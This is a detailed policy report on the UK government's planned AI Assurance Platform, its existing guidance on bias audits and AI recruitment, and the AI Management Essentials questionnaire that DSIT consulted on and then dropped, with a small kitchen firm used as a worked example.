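# The UK government's AI Assurance Platform, its contents, design and planned tools

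## What was the AI Assurance Platform, and was it ever opened?

The AI Assurance Platform was planned as a single website where UK businesses could learn how to check their artificial intelligence (AI) systems and show others that the systems can be trusted. The government announced it in November 2024. Two of the guides it was to include were already on GOV.UK, the government's website. No evidence has emerged that the platform ever opened.

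AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets relevant criteria, such as laws, standards or ethical guidelines. For example, a supermarket chain might buy a program that ranks job applications. To measure how it treats men and women, a tester feeds it pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and records the scores. The tester then evaluates whether any gap is acceptable under sex discrimination law, and communicates the result in a form that the supermarket, its applicants or a regulator can use. As DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) explains, the program's maker, the supermarket or an outside firm could do this work. It is called third-party assurance when the tester is independent of both maker and user.

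The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced the platform. Within DSIT, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA) handled assurance. The team began in 2018 as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and was renamed in 2024.

### The announcement of 6 November 2024

Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State at DSIT, announced the platform on the day he spoke at a Financial Times conference on AI. DSIT published a press release, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade* (2024), and a longer study of the assurance market, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024; "the 2024 market report"). DSIT wrote in the market report that it wanted a platform because many organisations, especially startups and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), could not work out which frameworks, standards and legal requirements applied to their own use of AI.

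All the material was new except for two resources. The team had launched the Portfolio, a collection of case studies, on 7 June 2023 with a blog post, *From principles to practice*. DSIT had published a beginner's guide, the *Introduction to AI Assurance*, in February 2024.

| Planned part | State on 6 November 2024 | What it is, or was to be |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to AI Assurance | Existing, published February 2024 | A beginner's guide |
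| Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques | Existing, launched June 2023 | A searchable collection of case studies |
| AI Essentials toolkit | New, with only its first tool in draft | A set of simple tools modelled on Cyber Essentials, the government's basic cyber security scheme |
| AI Management Essentials (AIME) | New, a draft out for consultation | The first AI Essentials tool, a self-assessment questionnaire; DSIT dropped it in February 2026 |

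In the market report, DSIT listed the Terminology Tool, a planned guide to the vocabulary of responsible AI, as a separate action and did not give it a place on the site, though accounts of the platform often include it. In the press release, DSIT also promised businesses clear steps for carrying out impact assessments and evaluations and for checking data for bias, but did not name the document that would contain them. It may have meant the Introduction, since that guide already included an overview of assurance techniques.

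The two official texts differ on whether the platform was already available. According to the press release, it "brings together guidance and new practical resources", but a few paragraphs earlier it is described as something that "will be" key to the government's support for business. In the market report, DSIT wrote that it "is seeking to develop" the platform. Nearly everything else in that passage is in the future tense. The platform "will act as" a one-stop shop and "will house" the existing guidance, and DSIT would add a set of tools over time.

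DSIT's phrase for the platform, "seeking to develop", is noticeably soft. By contrast, DSIT wrote that it "is developing" the Terminology Tool, and named an American and a British institute already working on it. It set a deadline of the end of 2024 for its plan to increase the supply of third-party assurance, and promised a public update on funding options by spring 2025. It gave the platform no opening date or budget. DSIT was a little firmer in the summary at the front of the market report, where it wrote that it will drive demand "by developing" the platform, but this too describes something not yet built. The market report deserves more weight than the press announcement because DSIT set out the plan there, and press offices tend to write about plans as though they were finished.

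Several reporters repeated the press office's account that the platform had launched. Computer Weekly's article, *UK government launches AI assurance platform for enterprises* (2024), gave the launch date as 6 November and reported that DSIT planned to develop new resources for the platform over time. Tech Monitor also reported a launch, but described the platform as "as yet unnamed by DSIT", which would be unusual for a working website. The trade magazine Electronic Specifier called it "newly launched" in *UK Government unveils new AI assurance platform*.

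Other sources described the platform as something the government had yet to build. The law firm Pinsent Masons told its readers that the government would drive demand by developing a platform. *What is AI assurance*, an undated explainer from BCS, the professional body for computing, says the government "will develop" it.

The articles reporting a launch add little to the press release. Computer Weekly and Tech Monitor both took their descriptions of the platform's contents from DSIT documents, and neither said it had used the site.

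### What can be shown to exist

A web search for the platform's name finds no GOV.UK page dedicated to it. This doesn't settle whether it opened, because DSIT could have opened the site under a different name, or a minister could have reported on its progress in answer to an MP's question. But the platform is also missing from several places where an open platform should appear.

One is the RTA's last blog post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), published on 22 January 2025, eleven weeks after the announcement. The team was closing the blog and directed readers looking for its future work to its Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection for practitioners, to the government's plans for digital services, and to DSIT's pages on GOV.UK and LinkedIn. It did not mention the platform, which would have been an obvious place to send readers if the team had just opened a one-stop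 shop for its own guidance.

The nearest thing to a single site is a search page on GOV.UK called *Find data ethics guidance, standards and frameworks*. Its entry for DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* (2025) is dated 30 January 2025, twelve weeks after Kyle's announcement. By January 2026 the page listed 33 documents, including both of the existing guides meant for the platform and DSIT's guidance on buying and using AI for recruitment, which a private employer could use.

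Much of the rest would be of little help to a small company trying to find out whether its chatbot is safe to sell. The list includes:

- the Data Ethics Framework, for government and the wider public sector
- the Technology Code of Practice, on how government should design, build and buy technology
- rules for social research that government carries out or commissions
- several papers connected with the UK Statistics Authority on the ethics of research and statistics
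- a register of AI systems in the Scottish public sector.

The finder looks like a separate project that happens to share two documents with the plan for the platform. It resembles the platform in being a single searchable place that appeared at about the right time and gathers guides that were previously scattered. But DSIT had promised a resource for AI developers and deployers, particularly startups and SMEs, with new tools made for them. The finder mostly serves officials and government researchers, and by January 2026, more than a year after the announcement, it had no AI Essentials tool. Neither the finder nor its entry for the Portfolio carries the platform's name.

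DSIT (2026) mentioned neither the platform nor AI assurance in the performance sections of its annual report for April 2025 to March 2026. Those sections covered four outcomes, including "technology you can trust". Under that heading, DSIT reported on online safety, cyber security, the AI Security Institute (the government body that tests the most advanced AI models) and backup systems for satellite navigation and timing. Its only indicator for this outcome was the share of adults who had recently encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online.

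The same sections also leave out the third-party assurance roadmap, which DSIT published in September 2025, so the lack of any mention of the platform doesn't show that it was never built. The omissions do suggest that assurance ranked fairly low among the things the department wanted Parliament to judge it on. The platform's potential audience had meanwhile grown, as the share of UK businesses using AI rose from 10% in January 2024 to 25% in January 2026, according to the same annual report.

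DSIT was still working on assurance in June 2026, when it set up a consortium of people from the field to help turn assurance into a recognised profession, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). BCS leads the group, whose tasks include developing a skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics, and working out what information assurance firms need access to. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said assurance would be "a massive part" of the government's efforts to put AI to work. The article doesn't mention a platform, but one of the consortium's aims is to raise the visibility of assurance, which is close to what DSIT had wanted the platform to do.

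None of this amounts to a cancellation, and no announcement of one has been found. DSIT may have quietly dropped the idea. It may have been waiting for new tools to put on the site. If so, the end of AIME, announced in DSIT's response to the consultation on *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*, would have removed the main reason to open it. Or officials may have decided that GOV.UK's ordinary pages were good enough. These are guesses, and the published record does not strongly favour any of them.

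### Who holds the work now

Responsibility for assurance was divided soon after the announcement, when the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit closed in January 2025 and its staff moved to three teams within DSIT. Those working on assurance in the wider economy joined the new AI Opportunities Unit. Those working on the public sector's own use of AI and data joined an enlarged Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, and researchers on public attitudes joined a team on digital inclusion. The stated aim was to put specialists close to the work of getting AI adopted. The move also left different teams responsible for guidance for businesses and guidance for public bodies, which is unlikely to have made a single site easier to build.

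Then the ministry itself went. Andy Burnham, on becoming prime minister in July 2026, abolished DSIT. The first reports came on 21 July, among them Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026), and the government published a fact sheet the next day, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Under the new arrangement:

- the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, took AI strategy, the use of AI across the public sector and the AI Security Institute
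- the business ministry became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, with the job of helping innovative firms to start and grow
- the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) took GDS.

The fact sheet has nothing on AI assurance.

Three ministers wrote to Parliament on 8 September about where DSIT's work had gone, and the Science and Technology Committee published their letter the next day. Koopman (2026) reported in the City AM newspaper article *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that AI growth, investment and infrastructure would go to the business department. She also reported that a "small number of policy areas" had not yet been assigned and that some staff were still waiting to learn where they would work. She did not list assurance among the settled areas.

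DCMS's chart of its senior posts, *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026), includes a unit called "Digital Strategy and Assurance". This unit is probably unrelated to the AI Assurance Platform. It belongs to the arm of GDS that works on transforming government's own digital services, so "assurance" there most likely means checks on government technology projects. No unit on the chart has AI assurance in its title.

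It is unclear from these documents which body now holds assurance policy. The business department is the best guess, because the assurance team had been in a unit concerned with AI and growth, and that department took over growth. The Cabinet Office is also possible, because it is responsible for AI strategy and Narayan now serves as AI minister in both the business department and the prime minister's office. Assurance could also be one of the areas that had not been assigned to a department in September. In November 2026 GOV.UK still listed DSIT, by then abolished, as the publisher of the 2025 roadmap, and labelled the roadmap as the work of the previous government.

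## What existing guidance was the platform to bring together?

The platform's two existing resources, the Introduction to AI Assurance and the Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques, both refer readers to technical standards, and the Portfolio also links to an international catalogue of tools. DSIT had also published a guide to buying AI for recruitment, the most practical of these resources, but did not name it as part of the platform.

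An invented example can illustrate how much the material would help a small business. A firm of 40 people makes commercial kitchens and gets 300 job applications a year. Its manager wants to buy a program that scores CVs so that she only has to read the 60 with the highest scores. She has no data scientist or in-house lawyer.

### The Introduction to AI Assurance

The Introduction, dated 12 February 2024, covers why assurance matters and how it fits into regulation, the main concepts and the bodies involved, what the techniques look like in practice, and what an organisation should do next. DSIT called it a "living, breathing document" that it would keep up to date, but the page shows no update since publication.

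The guide builds on five principles from the government's March 2023 white paper on AI regulation:

- safety: the system is secure and reliable, with continual checks for risks
- transparency: people can get a suitable explanation of the system
- fairness: the system does not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights
- accountability: it is clear who answers for the system at each stage of its life
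- contestability: people can challenge a harmful AI decision.

The principles are not law, and existing regulators interpret them for their own sectors. The principles describe what an AI system should achieve, and DSIT presents assurance as a way to achieve it and to prove that the system has done so.

DSIT divides assurance into measuring, evaluating and communicating. Measuring means gathering evidence on how the system behaves. DSIT recommends qualitative methods where the risks are still vague, such as the staff workshops a company holds in one of its examples, and reserves statistical tests for things that can be counted. Evaluating means comparing the evidence with an agreed benchmark, such as one in a standard or a regulator's guidelines. The results can then be communicated in an internal report, a dashboard, a public statement or, eventually, a certificate.

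One of the guide's worked examples resembles the kitchen firm's case. A growing company has built an AI system to sift job candidates and hires an outside auditor to check it for bias. The auditor agrees the scope with staff, obtains data and access to the system, measures which candidates get through, and finds that people who live in a certain area have a better chance. This may be unfair, since address can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, and the auditor helps the developers fix it.

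DSIT leaves out how the auditor measured the gap, how large a gap would matter and what the audit cost. The company in the example also built its own system and can give an auditor access to it, while the kitchen firm would be buying from a supplier who might refuse access.

The guide ends with five actions for organisations. They should:

1. check which existing laws apply, such as the UK GDPR (the main data protection law) and the Equality Act 2010
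2. train their staff
3. review internal governance, so that problems reach someone who can decide what to do
4. watch for new guidance from regulators
5. consider helping to write AI standards.

The last is optimistic for a firm of 40 people, and DSIT noted that SMEs are underrepresented in standards work. The advice is sensible for preparing an organisation, but it won't help the manager choose between two CV screeners.

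### The Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques

The Portfolio consists of case studies and a page that explains them. DSIT uses that page to define eight techniques and match each to stages in an AI system's life. The seven stages are scoping, data gathering and preparation, modelling and design, development, deployment, live operation and monitoring, and retirement.

| Technique | What it does | Stages DSIT matches it to |
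|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Anticipates effects on equality, human rights, data protection, the environment and so on | Scoping to live operation |
| Impact evaluation | Looks back at those effects once the system is in use | Live operation, retirement |
| Bias audit | Checks input data and outputs for unfair bias | Development to live operation |
| Compliance audit | Reviews whether a company follows its own policies and outside rules | All seven |
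| Certification | An independent body attests that a product, organisation or person has met an objective standard | Data gathering to live operation |
| Conformity assessment | Shows, before sale, that a product meets the expectations specified or claimed for it | Modelling and design to live operation |
| Performance testing | Compares performance with set numerical requirements | Modelling and design to live operation |
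| Formal verification | Uses mathematical methods to establish whether a system satisfies a requirement | Modelling and design to live operation |

Oddly, the chart shows no bias audit at the stage when developers gather and prepare input data, even though DSIT's own definition of such an audit covers that data. A buyer like the kitchen firm arrives later anyway, at deployment, when every technique except impact evaluation applies, so the chart does little to narrow its choice.

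Users can filter the case studies by type of AI, sector, regulatory principle, business function, technique, and whether the approach is technical, procedural or educational. The manager could pick "Human Resources" and "Bias Audit". The search page, *AI assurance techniques*, offers 11 technique labels, and DSIT's explanatory page defines all of them except data assurance, risk assessment and assurance warranty.

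Organisations submit case studies by emailing DSIT's assurance team, at an address belonging to a ministry that has since been abolished. The collection grew quickly at first. Burges Salmon's *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI* recorded fourteen case studies at the launch in June 2023. *AI assurance techniques*, by Whittaker, a lawyer at the same firm, counted 72 after a later update. GOV.UK's index, *Document type*, showed 75 pages in both June and November 2026.

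It is hard to tell when DSIT last revised the Portfolio. The explanatory page shows only its original date, 7 June 2023, but it uses the name the team took in 2024, so somebody has edited it without recording the change. The search page is dated 9 April 2026.

#### Two case studies

BABL AI is a company that audits software used in hiring and promotion. Its paper *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* describes an audit designed for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires such software to have a bias audit every year, with public results. BABL AI first asks questions to find out whether the client has tested its software enough to be worth auditing. The client then uploads documents to an online portal. Auditors inspect them, interview employees, watch parts of the client's bias testing and look at samples of the data and results. They then give one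 of three opinions: pass, minor remediations or fail.

The client runs the bias tests, and BABL AI checks that it ran them properly. BABL AI says this costs less than having auditors do the testing and exposes the auditors to less liability. It also relies on the client's honesty. BABL AI admits that companies "can still lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" in ways its auditors can't detect.

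The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) contributed a British example, the *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, which it developed with a grant from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. An employer works through the assessment before introducing an AI system that affects people's access to work or their working conditions. The employer first questions the supplier and records the answers, then uses them to decide whether a full assessment would be proportionate. If so, the employer involves its workforce, assesses the risks, documents how it will reduce them and sets up ongoing monitoring. IFOW also encourages employers to create a standing forum where managers and staff representatives can review the system.

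This would give the kitchen firm a process to follow, but the process is demanding and only partly suits the firm's needs. IFOW built the assessment around consulting workers and their representatives, whereas a CV screener mostly affects applicants who will never work at the firm. The assessment also includes a technical audit, and IFOW acknowledges that it does not specify how to choose a good technical auditor.

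DSIT warns that including a case study does not mean the government endorses the technique or the organisation behind it. The providers describe their own products. A salesperson could truthfully tell the kitchen firm that a product "features in the government's Portfolio", but that would be no evidence that the product works. The manager can use the Portfolio to learn what bias audits involve and who sells them, but she would still have to check the seller herself.

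### Standards and the OECD catalogue

A technical standard is a way of doing something, agreed by consensus in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It gives an assurer shared definitions, test methods, management procedures and sometimes pass marks, so a customer can tell what a result means and compare it with someone else's. DSIT wrote in the Introduction that "without standards we have advice, not assurance."

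DSIT then listed the standards relevant to each part of a bias audit. Some help to define bias, and others help to measure it or to manage the organisation around it. The question the manager most needs answered is "Is some bias acceptable?", but DSIT listed the numbers of two ISO documents beside it without summarising them.

For help with standards, DSIT directs readers to the AI Standards Hub, a website with a programme of events and training. Three bodies run it with government support: the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the UK's measurement standards. The Hub offers a searchable database of published and forthcoming standards, online courses, discussion forums and its own research. It does not audit or certify products. In May 2026, its undated "about" page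 still described the Hub as "a new UK initiative".

Oxford Information Labs' *AI Standards Hub pilot evaluation report* (2023) was favourable. Nearly 70% of survey respondents agreed that the Hub was already helping the UK's AI community to influence and engage with standards, and interviewees described it as a trusted one-stop shop. This is decent evidence that the Hub serves people who want to shape standards, but weaker evidence that it helps a kitchen manufacturer work out which standard to ask a supplier about.

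DSIT's Portfolio page also uses the phrase "one-stop-shop", for the catalogue of tools and metrics run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. So the platform would have been at least the third one-stop shop in the field. The Portfolio is a British collection of case studies of techniques in use, while the OECD catalogue is international and lists the tools and metrics themselves, with case studies attached. The two overlap because the OECD republishes Portfolio case studies. For example, the OECD's *Resaro's Bias Audit* (3 October 2024), which is also in the Portfolio, describes a test for a Singapore government agency of a program that helps teachers write student testimonials.

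Another shared entry would be more useful to the kitchen firm. The OECD's *NYC Bias Audit With Synthetic Data (NYC Local Law 144)* describes how the company FairNow tests software much as the supermarket's tester did, but with artificial CVs that vary signs of race as well as gender. The method doesn't need data from past applicants, which a small firm rarely has much of. However, artificial CVs may be less varied than real ones.

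### The recruitment guidance

DSIT published *Responsible AI in Recruitment* on 25 March 2024, with contributions from the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. No later update is listed. It was DSIT's first guide for a particular sector, and Burges Salmon noted that DSIT promised more "in the near future", including one on financial services. In its blog post *How AI assurance can support trustworthy AI in recruitment* (2024), the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit said it would work with industry bodies to get employers to adopt the guidance and would monitor the uptake of assurance techniques, but the unit closed ten months later.

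This guidance is the first to give the kitchen firm something like a procedure. Before approaching suppliers, the manager should write down what problem the program will solve, what it should produce and how staff will oversee it. She should also carry out an impact assessment, including the data protection assessment that the law requires, and consider how disabled applicants will cope with the program.

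Next she should ask suppliers for evidence, including what data they trained the program on, how accurate it is for different groups in the UK, the results of any bias audit, and a model card (a standard summary of a model's purpose, training data, performance and limits). After buying, she should run a pilot, have the supplier test the program again on her own applicants, train her staff, and tell applicants that the firm uses AI. Once the program is live, she should repeat the tests and give applicants a way to complain.

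DSIT also warns about risks specific to CV screening. A program that has learned from past hiring decisions may repeat their bias. Gaps in employment can count against parents, carers and people with long-term illnesses. Matching CVs to those of an "ideal" candidate tends to favour the groups who already hold such jobs.

DSIT's examples are less reassuring than it seems to have intended. In one, an audit shows that a CV-scoring system may disadvantage disabled and neurodivergent applicants. The employer buys it anyway and sends anyone who declares a disability to a human reviewer instead. This protects only applicants who declare a disability, and to do that they must know that AI is involved. But in another example, 40% of applicants had missed a notice about AI in the job description.

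The law has also changed since March 2024, when DSIT told employers to consider whether their use of AI fell under Article 22 of the UK GDPR, on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes as more permissive. A notice from the regulator, ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process with the right safeguards* (2026), says a decision now counts as automated if no human is meaningfully involved and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone.

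The kitchen firm's program very probably counts as automated decision-making if the manager never looks at the 240 lowest-scoring CVs. *AI and recruitment*, by the law firm Edwin Coe, calls CV screening a textbook example. The manager might easily not realise this. Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) says the ICO found that many employers fail to recognise their use of automated decision-making. The ICO's evidence came from more than 30 employers that had volunteered to talk to it, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026), and volunteers are probably more careful than most. The ICO put new draft guidance out for consultation in March 2026, and Edwin Coe expected the final version later in the year. A firm that relied only on DSIT's guide would not learn any of this from it.

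### Did businesses get "clear steps"?

It is unclear which document DSIT had in mind when it promised "clear steps" on impact assessments and bias checks, but only the existing guidance was available for businesses to read.

The promise roughly holds for impact assessments in recruitment. The kitchen firm knows to do one before procurement and another after buying the program but before using it. It can do the work itself or hire an auditor. DSIT links to templates from IFOW, Microsoft and the ICO, but doesn't say which would suit a firm of 40. An employer buying AI for other purposes has only the Introduction's short example of a waste company that adapts a questionnaire from an unnamed public source.

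The recruitment guidance lists BABL AI and Holistic AI among its resources for bias audits. Both companies have Portfolio case studies about New York's law. DSIT prefaces Holistic AI's *NYC Bias Audits* with a note that the example does not directly relate to the UK's regulatory principles. Holistic AI calculates an impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the software selects divided by the share it selects from the most successful group. It flags ratios below four-fifths, a threshold that the Equality Act does not contain. The calculation New York requires covers race and sex but omits age and disability, which the audit in DSIT's CV-screening example includes.

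Suppose the manager calculates the ratio anyway. Of her 300 applicants, 15 belong to one ethnic group, and 2 of them are in the top 60. The other 285 applicants fill the remaining 58 places. The rates are 13.3% and 20.4%, so the ratio is about 0.66, well below the threshold. But if one more of the 15 had displaced someone from the larger group, both rates would be 20% and the ratio would be 1. Her numbers are too small to show whether the program is biased. DSIT's guidance has no minimum sample size and no advice on what to do when there are too few applicants.

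She could rely on the supplier's evidence instead, though checking the training data depends on what the supplier will disclose. Some caution is reasonable, because after auditing several providers and developers of recruitment AI in 2024, the ICO made almost 300 recommendations for complying better with data protection law. DSIT advises that a supplier should be able to back up its claims, but doesn't say what a small customer should do if the supplier won't.

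No agreed procedure existed for DSIT to reproduce. In the Introduction, it described fairness and bias audit as "a currently underdeveloped area of research" and said that most audits measured only technical or statistical notions of fairness. The government funded four projects to address this. The UK government's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* records that one of them, by the company Coefficient Systems, was about identifying bias in automated CV screening.

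## What new tools were promised to businesses, and what happened to them?

AIME is the best documented of the new tools that DSIT promised businesses in November 2024. DSIT published a complete draft of AIME's questions, asked for comments, and announced fifteen months later that it would not take the tool further.

### The AI Essentials toolkit

DSIT modelled its AI Essentials toolkit on Cyber Essentials, which reduces security to controls in five areas and lets firms that have them get a certificate to show customers. DSIT wanted the toolkit to explain the main points of the long standards and frameworks on managing AI in words that a business could follow. DSIT planned several tools but named only AIME.

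Cyber Essentials was not an obvious model for reaching small firms. *AI Management Essentials (AIME) Consultation* (2025), from the chartered accountants' professional body ICAEW, cites a government survey in which only about a tenth of organisations, and even fewer SMEs, had heard of the scheme after ten years. Only 3% of small businesses held the certificate in 2025, according to Federation of Small Businesses (FSB) figures cited in *AI Essentials* (2026), a blog post by the security company CyberSmart. Cost and time put many of them off, and AIME would not even have offered a certificate.

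### What AIME contained

AIME was to be a free, voluntary questionnaire. DSIT's consultation draft, *AI Management Essentials* (2024), explains that officials reviewed existing frameworks and chose three to work from: ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in organisations; the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); and the EU AI Act, which is law. They identified themes common to all three and turned them into questions. Over the following year, they tested a prototype in three pilots with companies, then held workshops with regulators, government departments and SMEs. DSIT warned that completing AIME would not mean complying with any of the three frameworks.

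AIME's questions covered an organisation's processes and did not test its AI products. DSIT gave no detailed reason for this, but ISO/IEC 42001 is itself a standard for management systems. A hospital supplier and a kitchen manufacturer can also answer the same questions about management, while product tests would have to differ for each. The drawback is that AIME could have shown the kitchen firm's manager that she had no way to detect unfair results, but not whether her CV screener was producing any.

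The draft had ten sections under three themes.

| Theme | Sections | A sample question, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | AI system record; AI policy; fairness | Do you have clear definitions of fairness for AI systems that directly affect people? |
| Managing risks | Impact assessment; risk assessment; data management; bias mitigation; data protection | Have you defined the conditions under which you would have to stop using a system? |
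| Communication | Issue reporting; third-party communication | Can people report problems anonymously or in confidence? |

The draft had 54 questions, counting sub-questions, and all were multiple choice. Many had "yes" or "no" answers, and others used a scale such as "for all", "for some" or "not for any". A firm that answered "no" could often skip the questions that followed. If the kitchen firm had nothing in place beyond its CV screener, it would answer "no" when asked whether it kept a record of its AI systems, skip to the section on policy, answer "no" again, and so on, finishing after 27 questions. At least one of the draft's instructions was wrong, because it sent anyone who answered "yes" to question 5.1, on risk assessments, back to question 5.1.

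DSIT planned for the final version of the tool to rate each section and recommend actions based on the user's answers. It published neither the ratings nor the recommendations for consultation. The final version was also meant to be an interactive decision tree that showed users one question at a time. The design was loosely based on an online tool that helps firms prepare for Cyber Essentials.

DSIT was also considering requiring companies that sell AI to the government to complete the AIME questionnaire and show that they had basic processes in place. Public buyers could then use the answers when choosing a supplier. In the draft, DSIT wrote only that there might be opportunities to explore this, but in the market report published the same day it was "looking to embed" AIME in procurement in the medium term. A week later the minister for AI, Feryal Clark, called government procurement "a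 powerful lever" in a written answer to an MP (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). She pointed to the AIME consultation as a way to find out how such a rule would affect the market.

### What respondents thought of it

The consultation ran from 6 November 2024 to 29 January 2025 and had 16 questions, 11 of them about the tool. DSIT analysed 65 responses, 61 from the online form and 4 by email. It summarised them in phrases such as "the vast majority" and gave no counts. It also didn't say how many came from small firms, the tool's main intended users.

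DSIT reported that most respondents found AIME valuable, clearly structured and logically ordered, and that an "overwhelming majority" liked the idea of a decision tree. Organisations that published their own submissions were more divided, particularly on whether a small firm could cope with AIME.

CIPL (2025), a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth that is also funded by more than 85 member companies, called the questionnaire plain and easy to use. Responsible AI UK (2025), a network of researchers, did not think it overly burdensome, since many of the questions resembled existing data protection assessments. Small firms that had tried it told ICAEW that completing it properly would be "difficult and unrealistic", and they were not convinced that the benefits would justify the effort. A couple of them, though, had never thought of having an AI policy and now meant to consider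 one.

ICAEW didn't say how many firms took part, and it suggested that its members could advise businesses on the form, which would be paid work for accountants. I still expect small firms that went through the questions to judge how hard they are better than a think tank or a group of academics would.

#### Technical language

Respondents' main complaints about individual questions were technical terms and subjective wording. The draft defined "AI system" but not "AI", and ICAEW noted that many small firms can't tell when software they have bought contains AI. DSIT had suggested that a chief technology officer might answer the technical questions, with help from an AI ethics officer or a human resources manager. *BCS' Response* (Penketh, 2025) collected the views of six specialists. One of them, Gill Ringland, observed that in many SMEs the chief executive is also the technology and personnel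 chief, and would give the form low priority. Another, Luke Farley, thought the name "AI Management Essentials" would mislead, because the head of a small company might open it hoping to learn how to use AI but instead find a compliance list.

DSIT accepted most of this. It agreed that simpler terms, clear definitions and case studies would help, and said future guidance would use language closer to that of non-specialists.

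#### One form for everyone

DSIT had written a single questionnaire for companies of all sizes, whether they built AI or only used it. CIPL pointed out that the last section, on giving documentation to third parties, was relevant only to providers. ICAEW wanted the form to begin by asking whether a firm relied on other companies' AI, since this determines how much control the firm has. It also asked for "not applicable" and "I don't know" as answers, because its small firms had struggled, for example, to say what "fairness" would mean for a program that reads invoices.

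DSIT conceded that the scope was too broad and that AIME had "struggled to meet the diverse needs of different users". The department said it would consider separate routes for different organisations in later guidance. Respondents had already noticed that the decision tree could provide these routes, so the criticism supported finishing the tool at least as much as abandoning it.

#### Questions that buyers could not answer

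Question 7.2 asked firms that buy AI from others whether they had records of "the full extent of the data" used to train it. Question 7.3 asked whether they had checked that data for harmful bias. CIPL expected few firms to answer "yes" to question 7.2, because many suppliers don't publish enough about their training data. It suggested asking instead whether the firm had read any available documentation.

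CIPL said the makers of large language models were an exception and generally do provide such documents. Responsible AI UK disagreed, and some of its researchers work on AI tools for police forces. In their experience, the lack of information about these models' training data is a serious and growing problem, because nobody who builds on such a model can show that the result is unbiased.

DSIT acknowledged that buyers often can't see their suppliers' processes, but replied only that it would make clearer who future guidance was for. That might spare the kitchen firm a question it can't answer, but the manager still wouldn't know what her CV screener had been trained on. ICAEW had made the more useful proposal that suppliers share their AIME answers with customers. Emily Clark (2026) reported in *FSB Calls For AI “Model Cards” For Small Firms* that FSB has since asked for AI providers to publish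 model cards.

#### Ticking "yes"

A company could have answered "yes" to every question in AIME, because DSIT required no evidence. ICAEW warned that even honest firms could get "a false sense of assurance", since the processes they reported might not be good ones. This mattered most in procurement, where a supplier would be trying to win a contract. Alan Brown, another of the BCS specialists, expected superficial answers unless public buyers knew enough to probe them. DSIT recorded that respondents wanted some form of audit, but didn't address this in its reply.

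Most respondents thought a procurement rule would encourage good practice, but most also thought it could harm competition by burdening small suppliers. Responsible AI UK did not think it could harm competition, but Ringland did, because large companies could simply claim to meet international standards. CIPL favoured accepting certificates under other frameworks in place of AIME and applying the rule less strictly to low-risk systems.

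#### Links to the law

Some respondents asked DSIT to tie the questions to specific laws and standards. DSIT refused, saying there are too many and they change too quickly. This is odd, because officials had based AIME partly on the EU AI Act. The draft also linked to the data protection regulator's guidance and suggested answering complaints within 72 hours because that is the legal deadline for reporting a data breach. Responsible AI UK had specifically praised these references.

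### The decision to drop AIME

DSIT published its response on 6 February 2026, a year after the consultation closed. The PDF version, *Government response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials* (2025), has December 2025 on its cover, so the decision was probably made by then. It may have been made much earlier, since DSIT did not mention AIME or AI Essentials in its September 2025 roadmap.

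DSIT's decision not to publish AIME is easy to miss. In the summary at the front, DSIT wrote that it planned to "refine our approach". It did not state until its final reply, on procurement, that it "will not be publishing AIME" and so would not require suppliers to complete it. DSIT added that the recommended actions respondents wanted had always been part of the plan, and that it would look into templates and online tools to accompany future guidance.

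The responses do little to explain the decision. DSIT reported that respondents liked the tool and wanted it improved, and several of the improvements were small. DSIT's stated reasons were that AIME was meant to serve too many kinds of organisation and that other support for adopting AI already existed. Another possible reason, though this is speculation, is that the unit behind the platform plan was dispersed in the month the consultation closed, which would have left AIME without an obvious team to run it.

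The Government Digital Service still planned to update its procurement guidance, the "Buying AI" section of its AI playbook, in April 2026 to help public sector teams keep to standards of transparency and ethics. This approach gives buyers the work that AIME would have given to suppliers.

### What small firms were offered instead

DSIT said it would develop simpler guidance in place of AIME, covering only the basics of AI governance for SMEs that use AI, but it set no date. Web and news searches in early December 2026 found no such guidance, although they could easily have missed a page published without an announcement.

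In the meantime, DSIT pointed businesses to BridgeAI and the AI Adoption Hubs for help. BridgeAI funds and supports businesses adopting AI, and has its own adoption framework. The status of the hubs is unclear. In the September 2025 roadmap, DSIT wrote of supporting "the work of the UK's AI Adoption Hubs", as if they were already running, but five months later it was still "exploring the development of" them.

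Most of the support since then has aimed to get firms to use AI. Learning News reported that a government training scheme aims to reach 10 million people by 2030, including at least two million SME workers. On 1 December 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, one of DSIT's successors, announced a partnership with 17 technology and finance companies (*Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses*, 2026). It includes free training, half-price use of an AI receptionist for six months and 95% off some accounting software. Alongside these offers, the government promoted its own Cyber Action Toolkit, which gives small firms free, personalised steps against phishing, email hacking and ransomware. A kitchen manufacturer could get cheaper software through the partnership, but it would still need to find out how to check a CV screener.

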